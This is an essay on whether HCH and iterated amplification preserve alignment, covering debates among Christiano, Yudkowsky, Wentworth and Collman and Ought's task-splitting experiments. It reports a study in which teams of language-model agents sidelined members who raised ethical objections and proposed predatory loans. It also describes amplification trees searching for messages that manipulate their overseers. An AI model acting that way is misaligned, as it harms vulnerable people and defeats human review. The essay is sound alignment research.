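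Another researcher warned Christiano that a weak agent in the induction may behave well only because it can't do much. One commenter imagined an AI that doesn't care how much electricity it uses, where each new version needs ten times as much as the last. The first uses one watt, and nobody has reason to object for several rounds, but after ten rounds the latest uses ten gigawatts. Christiano confirmed that his property has to cover more than present behavior. An aligned agent must also judge stronger agents in a way that keeps them aligned and keeps them judging their successors in the same way. The researcher found this much less intuitive than saying that each agent is nice and can check that the next one is nice.

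Small failures also add up. If the property has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each round, it has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving 100 rounds but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. Making each round a smaller step should make it easier for one agent to judge the next, but it also adds rounds. Christiano acknowledged in 2017 that the chance of error might grow exponentially, in which case combining copies would have to do more than preserve good behavior. His proposals for making a group more reliable than its members are attempts at error correction.

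Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more basic objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He thinks an agent's good intentions can affect only what the agent understands. In the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following written rules, so well that the room seems to understand the language. Yudkowsky argues that if someone uses the room to order dinner, the man's taste in food has no effect on the order. He called Christiano's system, in which each copy works for a day and never sees the whole picture, a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

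His test case was Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on second derivatives. He imagined copies who know only arithmetic in the morning and can reach algebra by evening. He couldn't see how a tree of them would invent the method except by running, step by step, a program that none of them understood. Then they couldn't tell whether the program was using the method for good or evil, so their own goodness would make no difference.

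Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view, unalignment "isn't a thing that magically happens"; some particular optimization pressure has to produce it. He therefore wants to start with agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them without adding any, and repeat. If nothing in the system pushes towards a bad result, a copy's failure to understand the whole may make the system stupid but shouldn't make it hostile.

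If Wentworth is right, there is such a pressure, because the tree as a whole would be searching for the most persuasive message even though no node is trying to find it. Yudkowsky had described a deliberate version, in which the tree runs a search for whatever makes its members signal approval, and he expected the search to find ways of manipulating them. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, and that "we're back to square one" if they do. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people can split up difficult thinking without such optimization. He wanted to settle this by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and testing them.

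In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano later described what the copies would need to understand. He calls a question-answering system ascription universal if it is better informed than any particular computation simpler than itself. He believes the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has this property. If some part of the tree had in effect become a program for exploiting the woman's guilt, a universal HCH would know whatever that program knew, including why its message was so moving. This would answer Yudkowsky's objection, but the definition alone doesn't show that a tree of people could be universal.

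Teams of language models aren't HCH, but they provide some evidence about how well alignment survives when agents work together. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single models and to teams of the same model. In each task, the most profitable solution conflicted with the model developer's published ethical guidelines. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' solutions were better for business but less ethical. One task asked how a bank could make more money from consumer loans. The single model refused to target the most profitable customers and suggested programs to improve people's finances. According to a shorter account by Shen and colleagues, the team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that would refinance automatically.

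The way these teams handled objections resembles Wentworth's selection. When some agents raised ethical concerns or refused to take part, others ignored them, stopped emailing them and kept forwarding work among themselves. The agent that combined the contributions was then less likely to refuse. A node in HCH can't remove another copy from the tree, but a parent can have the same effect by leaving an awkward reply out of her summary. About 78 per cent of the gap remained when Shen and colleagues compared only proposals that completed the task, so refusals don't account for most of it. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from a team also found the teams' work less ethical, by 0.38 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

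The gap depended heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and nearly vanished on a task about treating hospital patients. On a news recommendation task, both the single model and the team behaved better than before, but the gap between them was just as large. The two OpenAI models in the study, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed no general gap.

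## Checks against the original intent

A tree with unlimited copies can use most of them to check one another's work. Joe Collman, later a researcher on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this point to defend HCH against Wentworth in 2021. He thought HCH could spend more than 99 per cent of its time on robustness, since nobody expects it to be efficient. He suggested sending the root's question unaltered to many teams, letting nodes look up their parents' questions, asking about ambiguity at every step, and having several copies do the same work. A node could also restate her question before answering it, and the root can review the final answer. The failures a check catches depend on who makes the comparison and what information she has.

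### Sending the same question to several teams

If the person at the top splits the question badly, all the work below her suffers. Collman wanted to avoid this single point of failure. For a complex question, he would set up something like a scientific community, or several, and pass on the original question word for word. Some teams would try different approaches, while others summarized and criticized their work and judged which approaches were promising. He expected more attempts to fail than succeed.

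The nodes who judge the teams compare several answers to the same question. Suppose three teams receive "Which of these three homes is best?" and the box of letters. Two of them split the question into fees, staffing and medical ratings, and recommend Northgate. The third has somebody read the letters, learns about the garden, and recommends Orchard House. The judges can then look into the disagreement, which they wouldn't have seen with only one team.

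The judges could easily lose the benefit of using several teams by taking a vote. Suppose each team independently has a 30 per cent chance of finding the garden. At least one of three teams will find it about 66 per cent of the time, but a majority will find it only 22 per cent of the time. With eleven teams the figures are 98 per cent and 8 per cent, so adding teams makes the vote worse. The judges have to read the reasons for a minority answer and be able to tell a good reason from a bad one.

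Forwarding the question protects only the first step. Each team eventually has to divide the question, and its members can then lose context in the usual ways. Forwarding also cannot supply anything that the root left out or learned after forwarding the question.

Collman was less sure that iterated amplification could use such methods. He thought extra caution need only multiply the human's training time by a constant. But most of the arrangements he would try first in HCH require a lot of work before anyone starts on the question, which is too much for a system that could actually be built.

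### Looking up and asking back

A node who can look up her parent's question can compare it with her own. If her question is "Which of these three homes has the highest medical rating?" and her parent's is "Which of these would be best for my mother?", she can see that the rating is a stand-in for that. She might answer "Northgate" and add that it has only a paved yard. This check is a good way to catch goal substitution, provided that the node looks up the parent's question.

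Looking up one level may not be enough. The copy checking the inspectors' staffing scales would find that her parent's question is about medical ratings. Her work fits that question, and that question fits the one above it. To notice intent drift, a copy has to read all the way up to the root. In a tree of ten levels, she would read at most nine questions, which takes a few minutes. The main drawback is the security risk, because anything harmful in the root's question then reaches every copy.

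A node who looks up sees only what people wrote, but she can learn what her parent was thinking by asking about ambiguity. Collman wanted nodes to ask at every step, even when nothing seemed suspicious. Before starting work, a node would send her parent a list of things the question might mean, such as "Best medically, best value, or best for someone in particular?" The woman could answer in a few seconds. This catches a misreading only if the node can think of the right meaning when she tries, so it misses cases like the mother's "fine", where the other meaning wouldn't occur to the node.

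Only the root can settle some of these questions, and she has limited time. If one in a million of the 1.1 billion nodes in the ten-level tree needs to ask her something, she will get about 1,100 questions, which will take her more than 90 hours at five minutes each. Wentworth described the same limit in human institutions. Bosses and legislatures can't write instructions that settle every odd case, and they don't have time to decide each one themselves, so judges and junior staff decide many of them. In HCH, copies of the woman would decide such cases. They would do it better than strangers, but they wouldn't know what she has learned since she was copied.

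### Restating the question

A node who looks up or asks back has to notice at least some sign of a misreading herself. If she restates the question in her own words before working on it, her parent can notice the misreading instead. The woman would immediately correct "You want the home with the highest medical rating," because she knows what she meant. Restating the question catches misreadings that the node feels sure about, which she is unlikely to find on her own.

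Pilots similarly read back an air traffic controller's instructions so that the controller can correct any errors. A correct readback shows that the pilot heard the altitude, but the controller may still have chosen the wrong one. In the same way, if a planner faithfully restates "She wants her mother to have the best possible medical care", the interpreter who guessed this will approve the restatement even if the guess was wrong.

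A restatement may also be too vague to expose the difference. "You want a home with a nice garden" will sound right to the daughter, even if the copy is picturing lawns and benches. It would help more if the copy said how she planned to answer: "I'd rank lawns with benches above vegetable plots, because they're less work for the residents." The daughter would object immediately. So a node should restate her question in enough detail to show how it will affect her answer, though a parent with many helpers may not have time to read it all.

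Exact copies make this check easier in one respect, because one copy's reading of a question is a fairly good guide to another's. In weak HCH a helper can't hold a conversation, but the parent can ask a separate copy, "What would you take 'Which of these three homes is best?' to mean?" The two readings may still differ, because people usually think harder about a sentence when they have to explain it than when they have to act on it. If the separate copy finds an ambiguity that the working copy would have missed, the parent can reword the question before anyone starts.

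### Several readers of the same words

Redundancy means giving several copies the same subquestion and comparing their answers with each other, but not with what the root wanted. It works best against random failures in individual copies. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that one day in a million he feels "an irresistible urge to watch the world burn". A group of copies should be able to overrule a copy that has this urge, so that the group goes wrong perhaps one day in a billion.

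Christiano sketched a method for this in 2016. Three agents discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and each votes for every proposal it approves of. The group then picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each agent is bad with a small probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are bad is about 3ε². If ε is 1 per cent, that chance is about 0.03 per cent.

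The more likely problem is that one of the three agents is bad. The two good agents must then recognize good proposals more often than chance, and Christiano gave an example in which they can't. Each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with different good answers cannot agree with each other, nobody can tell the bad answer from the rest, and the error rate stays at 1 per cent. The discussion also leaves each agent less time to think about its own answer.

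A commenter pointed out that the method relies on independent results and that three identical agents can't be usefully combined. Christiano agreed. He was assuming that a good agent behaves well on every input, and he treated agents that fail on particular inputs as a separate problem. Good copies may all fail together on a badly worded subquestion.

The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration. Each copy has a 20 per cent chance of misreading a subquestion, and the parent accepts the majority's reading. In the middle column, one question in ten misleads every copy, and each copy has an independent one-in-nine chance of misreading each of the other questions, so the overall chance for a single copy is still 20 per cent.

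| Readers | Majority wrong if misreadings are independent | Majority wrong if half are shared | Majority wrong if all are shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 20% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.0% | 20% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 10.0% | 20% |

Five independent readers are a real improvement on one, but adding copies doesn't help if the wording misleads them all in the same way. If half the misreadings are shared, extra copies can't bring the error below 10 per cent. Copies of one person have the same vocabulary and blind spots, so they probably share many of their misreadings.

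Agreement can then make the parent too confident. If there is only one wrong reading and the five copies are independent, they will all choose it about three times in 10,000. A parent who assumes they are independent should be 99.9 per cent sure of a unanimous answer. If the copies always misread together, their answers are always unanimous, and she should be only 80 per cent sure.

A machine that imitates the tree has the same weakness, since one model answers at every node. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern about alignment research done by AI agents. Their work is more correlated because they share weights, training processes and sources of data, and the paper gives this as one reason to expect their errors to be harder to spot than human ones.

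Rewording the question should help more than giving the same wording to more copies. The woman could ask one copy which home is best, another where her mother would be happiest, and a third which choice the family would most regret. A copy who would misread one wording may well understand another, and if the answers differ, the woman has a reason to ask why. She could also give the copies different material to read. Using several versions protects her against a phrase that happens to mislead, but she writes them all herself and may leave the same thing out of each.

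### Would careful people find the right checks?

Collman and Wentworth disagreed about whether people could be trusted to choose such checks and use them well. In a post about his plan for alignment research, Wentworth had dismissed HCH in passing as an infinite bureaucracy. Replying to the post, Collman granted that HCH wouldn't reliably work on its task, because the copies would answer the question only if they wanted to. But he argued that the copies would share all their unselfish values and that, with strong HCH, they could adopt any form of organization they liked.

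Wentworth replied that the main difficulty is that people are bad at finding new ways to split problems neatly, which he had written about in *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*. He added that it is hard to tell who has done a good job on a question without already knowing something about the subject.

Collman thought this mostly showed that HCH would be inefficient. He didn't claim that HCH could solve every kind of problem, but he saw no strong reason why a tree of copies of a capable and cautious person would return a wrong or misaligned answer. The copies might instead admit their limits and suggest how to proceed.

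Wentworth insisted that the problem was capability. A person who can't tell real experts from prestigious fakes in some field probably can't identify someone who can, so she can't delegate the job. If the top-level question doesn't convey what the root wants, only the root can correct it. HCH spends 99 per cent of its time on robustness only if the root decides that it should and works out how to make that effort useful.

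He also objected to people answering each problem someone named by saying that the humans could just do something about it. This implied a "giant unstated list" of things people must do for HCH to work, and he wanted to see the whole list in advance. If the root asked her copies to write it, they would have to know which questions to ask, and so would the copies they consulted. He asked where this would end and why the result would have no gaps.

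Collman answered with the checks described above and accepted that there was such a list. He said that was why the scheme had a human in it, and that anyone who could write down everything required of her probably wouldn't need her. He was picturing a hand-picked team at each node, with carefully selected tools and plenty of data. People had found a remedy for each problem raised so far, and he was "pretty confident" that his team would find those remedies or better ones, given a couple of weeks and access to their own HCH. He thought anyone who hoped for more certainty from a scheme that relies on people would be fooling themselves, because even with the full list they would be guessing whether the team met it.

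Wentworth thought this was roughly the crux. People can tell by watching HCH whether it is asking the right questions only if they already know what those questions are. They can't see that it has overlooked something if they have overlooked it too. So if they can't work out beforehand what HCH needs to do, having HCH won't help them work it out. He admitted that people's own reasoning has the same problem, but they have nothing better to fall back on there. He therefore preferred an accurate simulation of people thinking for a long time, which would do as well as those people would have done anyway.

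He didn't think forwarding the question unaltered would solve the problem either. He argued that an English statement of a problem is already a proxy for the problem itself. In his own research, he could easily set out to formalize "knowledge" or "abstraction" and end up with something that fitted the word but not the idea behind it. He said the same thing happens all the time in software engineering, where a boss can explain the whole problem in reasonable detail, without dividing it, and the staff may still build the wrong thing.

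The exchange ends there, with several of Wentworth's points unanswered. Collman didn't say how a person who can't recognize expertise would judge between his teams, or where the search for missing questions would stop. He also didn't answer the argument that the English question is already a proxy, which matters because more teams and more pointers can't supply what the woman never put into words.

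Wentworth's claim about feedback is too strong, though. The judges of the three teams didn't know to ask about a garden, but they could see that one team disagreed and find out why. A daughter who reads "You want the home with the highest medical rating" learns that something has gone wrong, even if she didn't know beforehand what it would be. Wentworth is right about an omission that all the teams share, since it causes no disagreement. He is also right that only the woman can correct her own question, but a node can prompt her to do so by asking whom the home is for.

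### When the root reads the answer

Only the woman can compare the final answer with what she wanted. Suppose it reads, "Northgate. It has the highest medical rating and had no falls last year." Both statements are true, and they sound like things a good daughter should care about. If she is thinking about falls that week, she may not think of the garden at all. A good answer to the wrong question looks much like a good answer to the right one, and she has to notice the part that some copy left out three levels down.

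Her review is also weakest on complicated questions, where she most needs help. Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification because human judgment can't guide a learner on tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. On such questions she has to rely on other copies to help her check the answer, and a copy asked "Is Northgate's rating accurate?" will confirm that it is.

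Review also changes the mix of errors. Suppose 100 answers are wrong, 50 in a way that shows and 50 in a way that doesn't. If the reviewer catches 90 per cent of the visible errors and 10 per cent of the hidden ones, she misses 5 visible errors and 45 hidden ones. Her review is well worth doing because it halves the number of wrong answers, but 90 per cent of those that remain are hidden errors, up from half.

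This gets worse if the answers have been shaped to win her approval. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that AI agents' research is optimized for human approval more than people's research is, so its errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The copies in HCH want to help the woman rather than please her, but a reply may still have reached her because each parent on the way up found it convincing.

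Review works much better when the woman would recognize the mismatch on sight. People can often judge a result against a goal they couldn't have specified, which is why AI researchers use human judgments to train machines on such goals. She might never have thought to write that residents must be allowed to do their own digging. But if the answer says, "Orchard House has lovely grounds, and a contractor looks after them," she will know at once that her mother would hate it.

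For that to happen, the answer has to include the contractor. The woman can improve her chances by asking for more than a recommendation, such as what an ordinary day in May would be like for her mother at each home, or why a sensible family might choose the runner-up. A copy who has to argue for Orchard House will probably mention the garden plots, even if everyone else thought them minor. The woman can then rewrite her question and start again. Her new wording is still a proxy for what she wants, but a better one, because it includes something she hadn't known she needed to say.

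She can do this because she knows her mother. If she had asked whether a clause in Northgate's contract was enforceable, she probably couldn't have told a right answer from a wrong one. She also has to recognize the mismatch in time. If she notices it only when she visits in June and finds her mother looking out at the paving, her review has worked, but the deposit is gone and Orchard House may be full.

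## Experiments with people who saw only part of a task

The example of the daughter and her care homes is fictional, and most arguments about such cases rest on intuition. Between 2018 and 2020, Ought ran experiments that put people in a position similar to a node's. Some worked as a tree to answer reading questions, others wrote programs in ten-minute turns, and others judged single steps of arguments about film reviews. The participants weren't copies of one person, so the results are only indirect evidence about HCH, but they include real cases of people losing the meaning of a text.

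### Reading questions in 90-second turns

Ought built a web app called Mosaic for answering questions by splitting them into a tree of subquestions. In late 2018 it held seven one-hour sessions online, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In all but one session they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each participant saw one node's workspace at a time and usually had 90 seconds to work on it. SAT passages were then at least 500 words long, so most people couldn't have read a whole one in a single turn.

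A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when each participant saw only part of the task. Ought doesn't say whether that means elapsed time or the participants' combined working time. If it means combined working time, each question needed at least 40 to 80 turns and about twelve times the labor of a single reader. If it means elapsed time, with several people working at once, the total labor was higher still. The participants solved only a few of the questions they tried, because the sessions were too short. Ought was confident that they could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. Overall, it concluded that splitting up thought seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

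Ought learned more from the sessions about how to run such experiments than about whether trees work. Ninety-second turns made people frantic, so Ought became more interested in limiting how much a node could read and write, for example to 400 characters each way. That is about 70 words, far more than Christiano would allow a low-bandwidth overseer. The participants also lacked shared habits. They never settled whether a node who didn't need all her time should use it anyway or give it back. Copies of one person would have less trouble, since each could guess what the others would do.

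To save time, Ought introduced "oracles", people with full background information and no time limit. They answered the subquestions that seemed least informative about whether splitting could work, and left the rest to ordinary participants. But an oracle knows what a subquestion is for, so she can often work out what a badly worded one was supposed to mean. A tree with oracles may therefore lose less context than the same tree without them.

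### Programming in ten-minute turns

In the Relay experiment, people took turns working on one problem instead of splitting it into a tree. Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the amplification paper, suggested the game, and Ben Goldhaber ran it for Ought from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematics and programming. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player got the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes a new player took over the notes and code, and so on until somebody found the answer that the website accepts.

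Ought first reported 98 players, 40 problems and about 47 hours of work. A later account gives 103 players and 48 hours. In both accounts, the players solved four problems.

The low success rate, four out of 40, may partly reflect how short most of the chains were. The 281 turns averaged about seven per problem, or 70 minutes, and one player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. Fifteen of the problems had fewer than five turns, so some chains stopped when a lone programmer might also have been only partway through. Some failures were close, including one problem where thirteen turns produced an answer that was wrong by one hundred-millionth. Relay was probably slower than working alone, but nobody measured by how much.

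The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of one line of code. The problem was to count numbers that use all ten digits and in which neighboring digits differ by one. The program kept a record of which digits a number had used, and the faulty line marked the first digit as unused. Only one ten-digit number qualifies, 9876543210, and a program with this bug would miss it because the 9 appears only at the start. The mistake was still there when the last player finished. Each player had ten minutes to understand the problem, the notes and the code, which was too little time to find one bad line in a program that mostly worked.

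The players lacked the time to use the context rather than the context itself, since all of them could read the original problem. One player later described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when the notes gave a self-contained job. On a problem about prime numbers, for instance, the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A programmer can write that test in ten minutes without knowing what it's for, because it doesn't depend on the larger problem. Finding a bug, by contrast, often requires understanding both the problem and the program.

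Ought thought three habits were helpful when handing over:

- spending part of a turn on the next player's behalf, by tidying the notes and restating the problem in simpler terms
- writing tests for the parts of a program
- keeping a list of tasks that shows which are ready to start and which are still too vague

Players also began using brackets and crossed-out text to show which notes a newcomer could skip. Another rule Goldhaber learned was to decide what a piece of work should produce before deciding how to do it.

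The habit of writing tests might have helped the 41 players catch the bug, since a test that counted the ten-digit numbers would have returned zero instead of one. Restating the problem is riskier, because a node deep in HCH may have only the restatement, whereas a Relay player who doubted a restatement could check it against the original.

Ought didn't think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies work best. Players needed several turns to learn that their job was to improve things for the next person, but the average player had about three. Some players couldn't have solved the problems alone either. Players also had no good reason to trust code they inherited from strangers.

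### Judging answers instead of producing them

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking people to split up tasks and had them split up the evaluation of answers instead. One reason, according to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), was that any task of interesting complexity needed an enormous tree of subtasks. Another was that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku.

In the new game, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album. She could read at most 650 characters, so she never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it offered her different answers. One was honest and the other was trying to fool her, though neither could misquote the review. She could ask up to six questions, and each question started another game, in which a different judge chose between two answers to it.

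These trees also grew large. If every judge asks six questions, there are 6 games on the first level, 36 on the second and 216 on the third. One tree ran for more than two months and still had no answer after 42 subquestions and 195 turns by 22 people. Ought said in October 2019 that it hadn't yet shown the method to be reliable. Even skilled participants sometimes misread the question or the text, and many of the strategies they found worked only under the rules of this game.

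### Arguments about film reviews

The next experiment was simpler, because the experts wrote the whole argument beforehand and the judges couldn't ask questions. Ought published the results in January 2020. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. She had to be at least 90 per cent sure whether the claim was true or false. She then built the best case she could for the claim, even if she thought it was false, using subclaims to support it and quotes from the review to support each subclaim. A second expert chose other quotes to undermine each step.

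Each judge saw only one step. Some saw a subclaim and the quotes for and against it, and said how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and said how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Ought calls this structure of claim, subclaims and quotes a depth-2 tree. At depth 1 the quotes supported the main claim directly, and at depth 0 the judges saw only the claim. The analysis covers 49 trees and 2,722 judgments.

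Ought combined these judgments into a verdict using a weakest-link rule, which accepts the main claim only if every step in its tree passes. For example, if a step needs 50 per cent to pass and an argument's four steps score 90, 85, 80 and 40 per cent, the rule rejects the claim. This is sensible for an argument that needs all its parts, because otherwise a dishonest expert could hide one bad step among good ones.

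But the rule can also reject many true claims. If a sound step has a 90 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others, a sound argument with four steps passes only 66 per cent of the time. Ought hoped eventually to use trees of depth 5. If each claim in such a tree has three subclaims, there are 121 steps to judge, and even if each sound step has a 99 per cent chance of passing, a sound argument passes only about 30 per cent of the time.

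At least four people judged each step, and the experimenters combined their answers into one score by taking a percentile. For example, if four judges said 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile would be 17.5 per cent. The step passed if this score was above a threshold. After seeing the data, the experimenters looked for the percentile and threshold at each depth that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 per cent of the accepted claims true.

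| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51. The arguments therefore helped, but even at depth 2 the method rejected more than half of the true claims. At depth 0 the judges had no basis for a decision, so the accuracy of 0.55 suggests roughly how much the choice of settings alone can add. Ought says the results don't show whether depth 2 is better than depth 1. With 49 trees, chance alone could change an accuracy of 0.69 by about 13 percentage points in either direction.

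Other settings gave worse results. Accuracy was 0.59 with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. With the median and a threshold of 75 per cent it was 0.55, no better than judging the claims without any evidence. The judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing what they read, even when the expert who wrote the claim knew it was false. The best settings at depth 2 used the 1st percentile, which is close to the lowest score any judge gave, so in effect one doubtful judge could get a claim rejected.

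### "Kids" and "brats"

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotes from the review, slightly simplified here, in which the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and complained about "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, which a reader of the whole review could work out because, for example, one of the activists had graduated from college. A judge who sees only the quotes will naturally picture teenagers.

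Ought found this pattern in many of the claims and described it with two probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the short quote and t the full review. Then

P(S | q) > 0.6 and P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A judge who reasons correctly from the quote alone should think the claim more likely true than false, while one who has also read the review should be almost sure that it's false.

The second expert had read the review and could see the problem, but could show the judge at most 200 characters of it. In some cases a quote of about 300 characters would have been enough. In others the evidence was scattered through the review, which might be 5,000 characters long.

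Suppose, as an invented example, that the review contains four small hints about the activists' ages, each of which halves the odds that they are in high school. From the quote alone, the judge puts the probability at 60 per cent, or odds of 3 to 2. All four hints would lower the odds to 3 to 32, or about 9 per cent. If only two hints fit into 200 characters, the odds are 3 to 8 and the judge's estimate is still 27 per cent. That step fails if the threshold is 50 per cent but passes if it is 23 per cent, the threshold that worked best for the depth-2 trees.

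Choosing better quotes often can't fix this, because the judge is missing an interpretation that the review doesn't state. A short statement like "The reviewer means immature adults" would clear the matter up, but the reviewer had no reason to write it. Ought suggested letting the second expert make such claims and support them with quotes, though it hadn't tried the idea. The judge would then have to decide whether to believe the second expert. The evidence would be as scattered as before, so settling the dispute would take a larger tree.

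The mother's remark that Northgate "would be fine" could mislead a copy in the same way. The judges had some protection, because an expert who knew the whole text was watching for misleading quotes. A tree that reads everything in fragments may have no such expert. But a node who can send questions could ask, "How old are the activists?", which the judges couldn't do, though the word "kids" gives her no reason to wonder.

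Ought reviewed the mistakes made with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, and counted nine false claims that the method had accepted. (The accuracy of 0.59 for these settings implies eight.) Judges' failure to notice missing evidence contributed to eight of the nine, and ambiguous or figurative language contributed to three.

In one case the main claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements, that it criticized Chinese Communism, that its reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spreading. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, but none of the subclaims mentioned this. The judges treated being glad that the film was spreading as being glad that its politics were spreading.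 The second expert couldn't point this out because there was no way to quote something that wasn't in the review.

The method also rejected twelve true claims. In six of those cases, the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect to fit into a convincing small tree. For example, one review spends a long paragraph on the indignities that a woman called Ruth puts up with before she snaps, such as sitting in traffic behind a smoking pickup truck and having a stranger spoil the plot of her book. The paragraph makes the film sound good, but no single sentence in it is much evidence of the film's quality. Small trees weren't the only cause, since mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the twelve rejections.

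### What strangers can show about copies

Ought listed further weaknesses of the film review experiment. Its own employees, who knew what the experiment was for, wrote both the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Judges of a main claim at depth 2 saw up to 600 characters, while judges at depth 1 saw up to 400. Many people judged more than one step of the same tree, so some may have had context they weren't supposed to have. Ought did ask judges about this, and threw out the judgments of those who said they had such context.

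The results are also limited because the participants, unlike the copies in HCH, were different people with different skills and habits. Replacing them with copies of one capable person would probably have made Mosaic's sessions smoother and removed the players who couldn't solve Relay's problems at all. It might not have helped the judges of the film reviews, because copies would disagree less and the best results at depth 2 came from heeding the most doubtful of about seven judges. If one copy pictures teenagers when she reads "kids", the others probably will too, leaving no judge to doubt that reading. The misreading came from the words and from what the judge couldn't see, so this result is more likely than the others to carry over to HCH.

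The trees were also tiny. A depth-2 argument had 4.2 steps on average, and even the game that ran for two months had only 42 subquestions. Wentworth's catchy messages, for example, would have had very few levels to pass up through. A small tree can show that a particular kind of mistake happens, but it gives little idea of how often the human copies in a tree with billions of nodes would notice and correct it.

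None of the experiments tested whether a tree of people still serves the values of the person at the top. SAT questions and Project Euler puzzles have the same right answer whoever asks them, and the film review judges had to match an expert's verdict about a text. This made Ought's tasks easy to mark, but it also meant there was no personal purpose to lose. To test for intent drift, an experimenter could find someone with a real decision to make and a private reason for caring about it, such as a woman choosing a home for her mother. The experimenter could pass her question through a tree of people and compare the answer with what she chooses after reading all the material herself.

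### What Wentworth and Shah made of the results

Wentworth cited Relay as evidence in his post attacking HCH. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless. Players spent their turns catching up and repeating one another's work until somebody, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone. Wentworth concluded that people had completely failed to split the problems, and that anyone who had worked at a company should have expected this. He still praised Ought for running the test.

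Part of this story fits the other accounts, such as the ten-page document that took a whole turn to read. But the players solved only four problems, and three people solved one of those by quickly building on each other's work, so the lone solver can account for at most three. Wentworth also recalled telling Christiano in the summer of 2019 that the coming experiments would fail. Relay had finished the previous November, so he either had the date wrong or was thinking of a different experiment.

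His stronger evidence comes from ordinary work. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract, her lawyer knows the law, and neither has the other's knowledge. Wentworth expects an owner who is also a legal expert to end up with a much better contract than the two of them together. He thinks people still have no good general solution to this problem, despite having had centuries and plenty of money to find one. Unlike Relay, this example is about a person's purpose getting lost when she explains it to someone who means well. Copies of the owner would know more about what she wants than her lawyer does, but no more about the law than she does.

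A commenter objected that companies obviously achieve things that individuals can't, often by dividing up the work. Wentworth agreed that some problems can be split, as assembly lines show. He said the relevant question is whether solving alignment requires solving at least one subproblem that people can't split without missing something crucial.

Rohin Shah had expected Relay to go badly but was still hopeful about HCH. Before anyone had played, he guessed that ten-minute turns would make one hard problem take more than 50 times as long, or over 250 hours of work from about 1,500 players. For an easier problem, he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the notes and just work out the answer. He later said that the players could probably have done much better if they had agreed on a method beforehand, and that he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute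 turns.

Shah thought Ought had chosen very hard tests on purpose. Success would have helped build a case for safety, but failure wouldn't imply that splitting up thought can't work. He didn't expect a small group of people to solve hard textbook exercises this way without extra tricks, such as automating some of the steps. He agreed with a commenter that amplification might then work even if nobody could ever demonstrate it with people.

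Since Wentworth and Shah both expected Relay to fail, its failure gives little reason to prefer one view to the other. A success would have been much more informative because it would have surprised them both. Shah's position is reasonable, but if small groups are bound to fail whether or not HCH would work, no affordable experiment with people will count for much against HCH. The case for HCH would then have to rest on theory or on trials with machines.

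The people who ran the experiments made only modest claims about them. Goldhaber said that groups hadn't found the problems easy to solve, but that he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were the cause. Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, wrote that its experiments up to then had been meant to get feedback on the setup, "not to gather object-level data". Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* announced the film review results on a forum. Wei Dai commented that the results "do not seem very conclusive". He couldn't find anything more recent and asked what had happened. Ought had moved on to splitting up research questions for language models to answer, which Stuhlmüller called the natural continuation of its work with people.

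## Experiments with language models answering subquestions

An experimenter can run the same language model a thousand times on different subquestions, and every run starts with the same knowledge and tendencies. A run has no access to the text given to other runs unless a program passes it along. In both ways, the runs resemble the nodes of HCH more closely than Ought's participants did.

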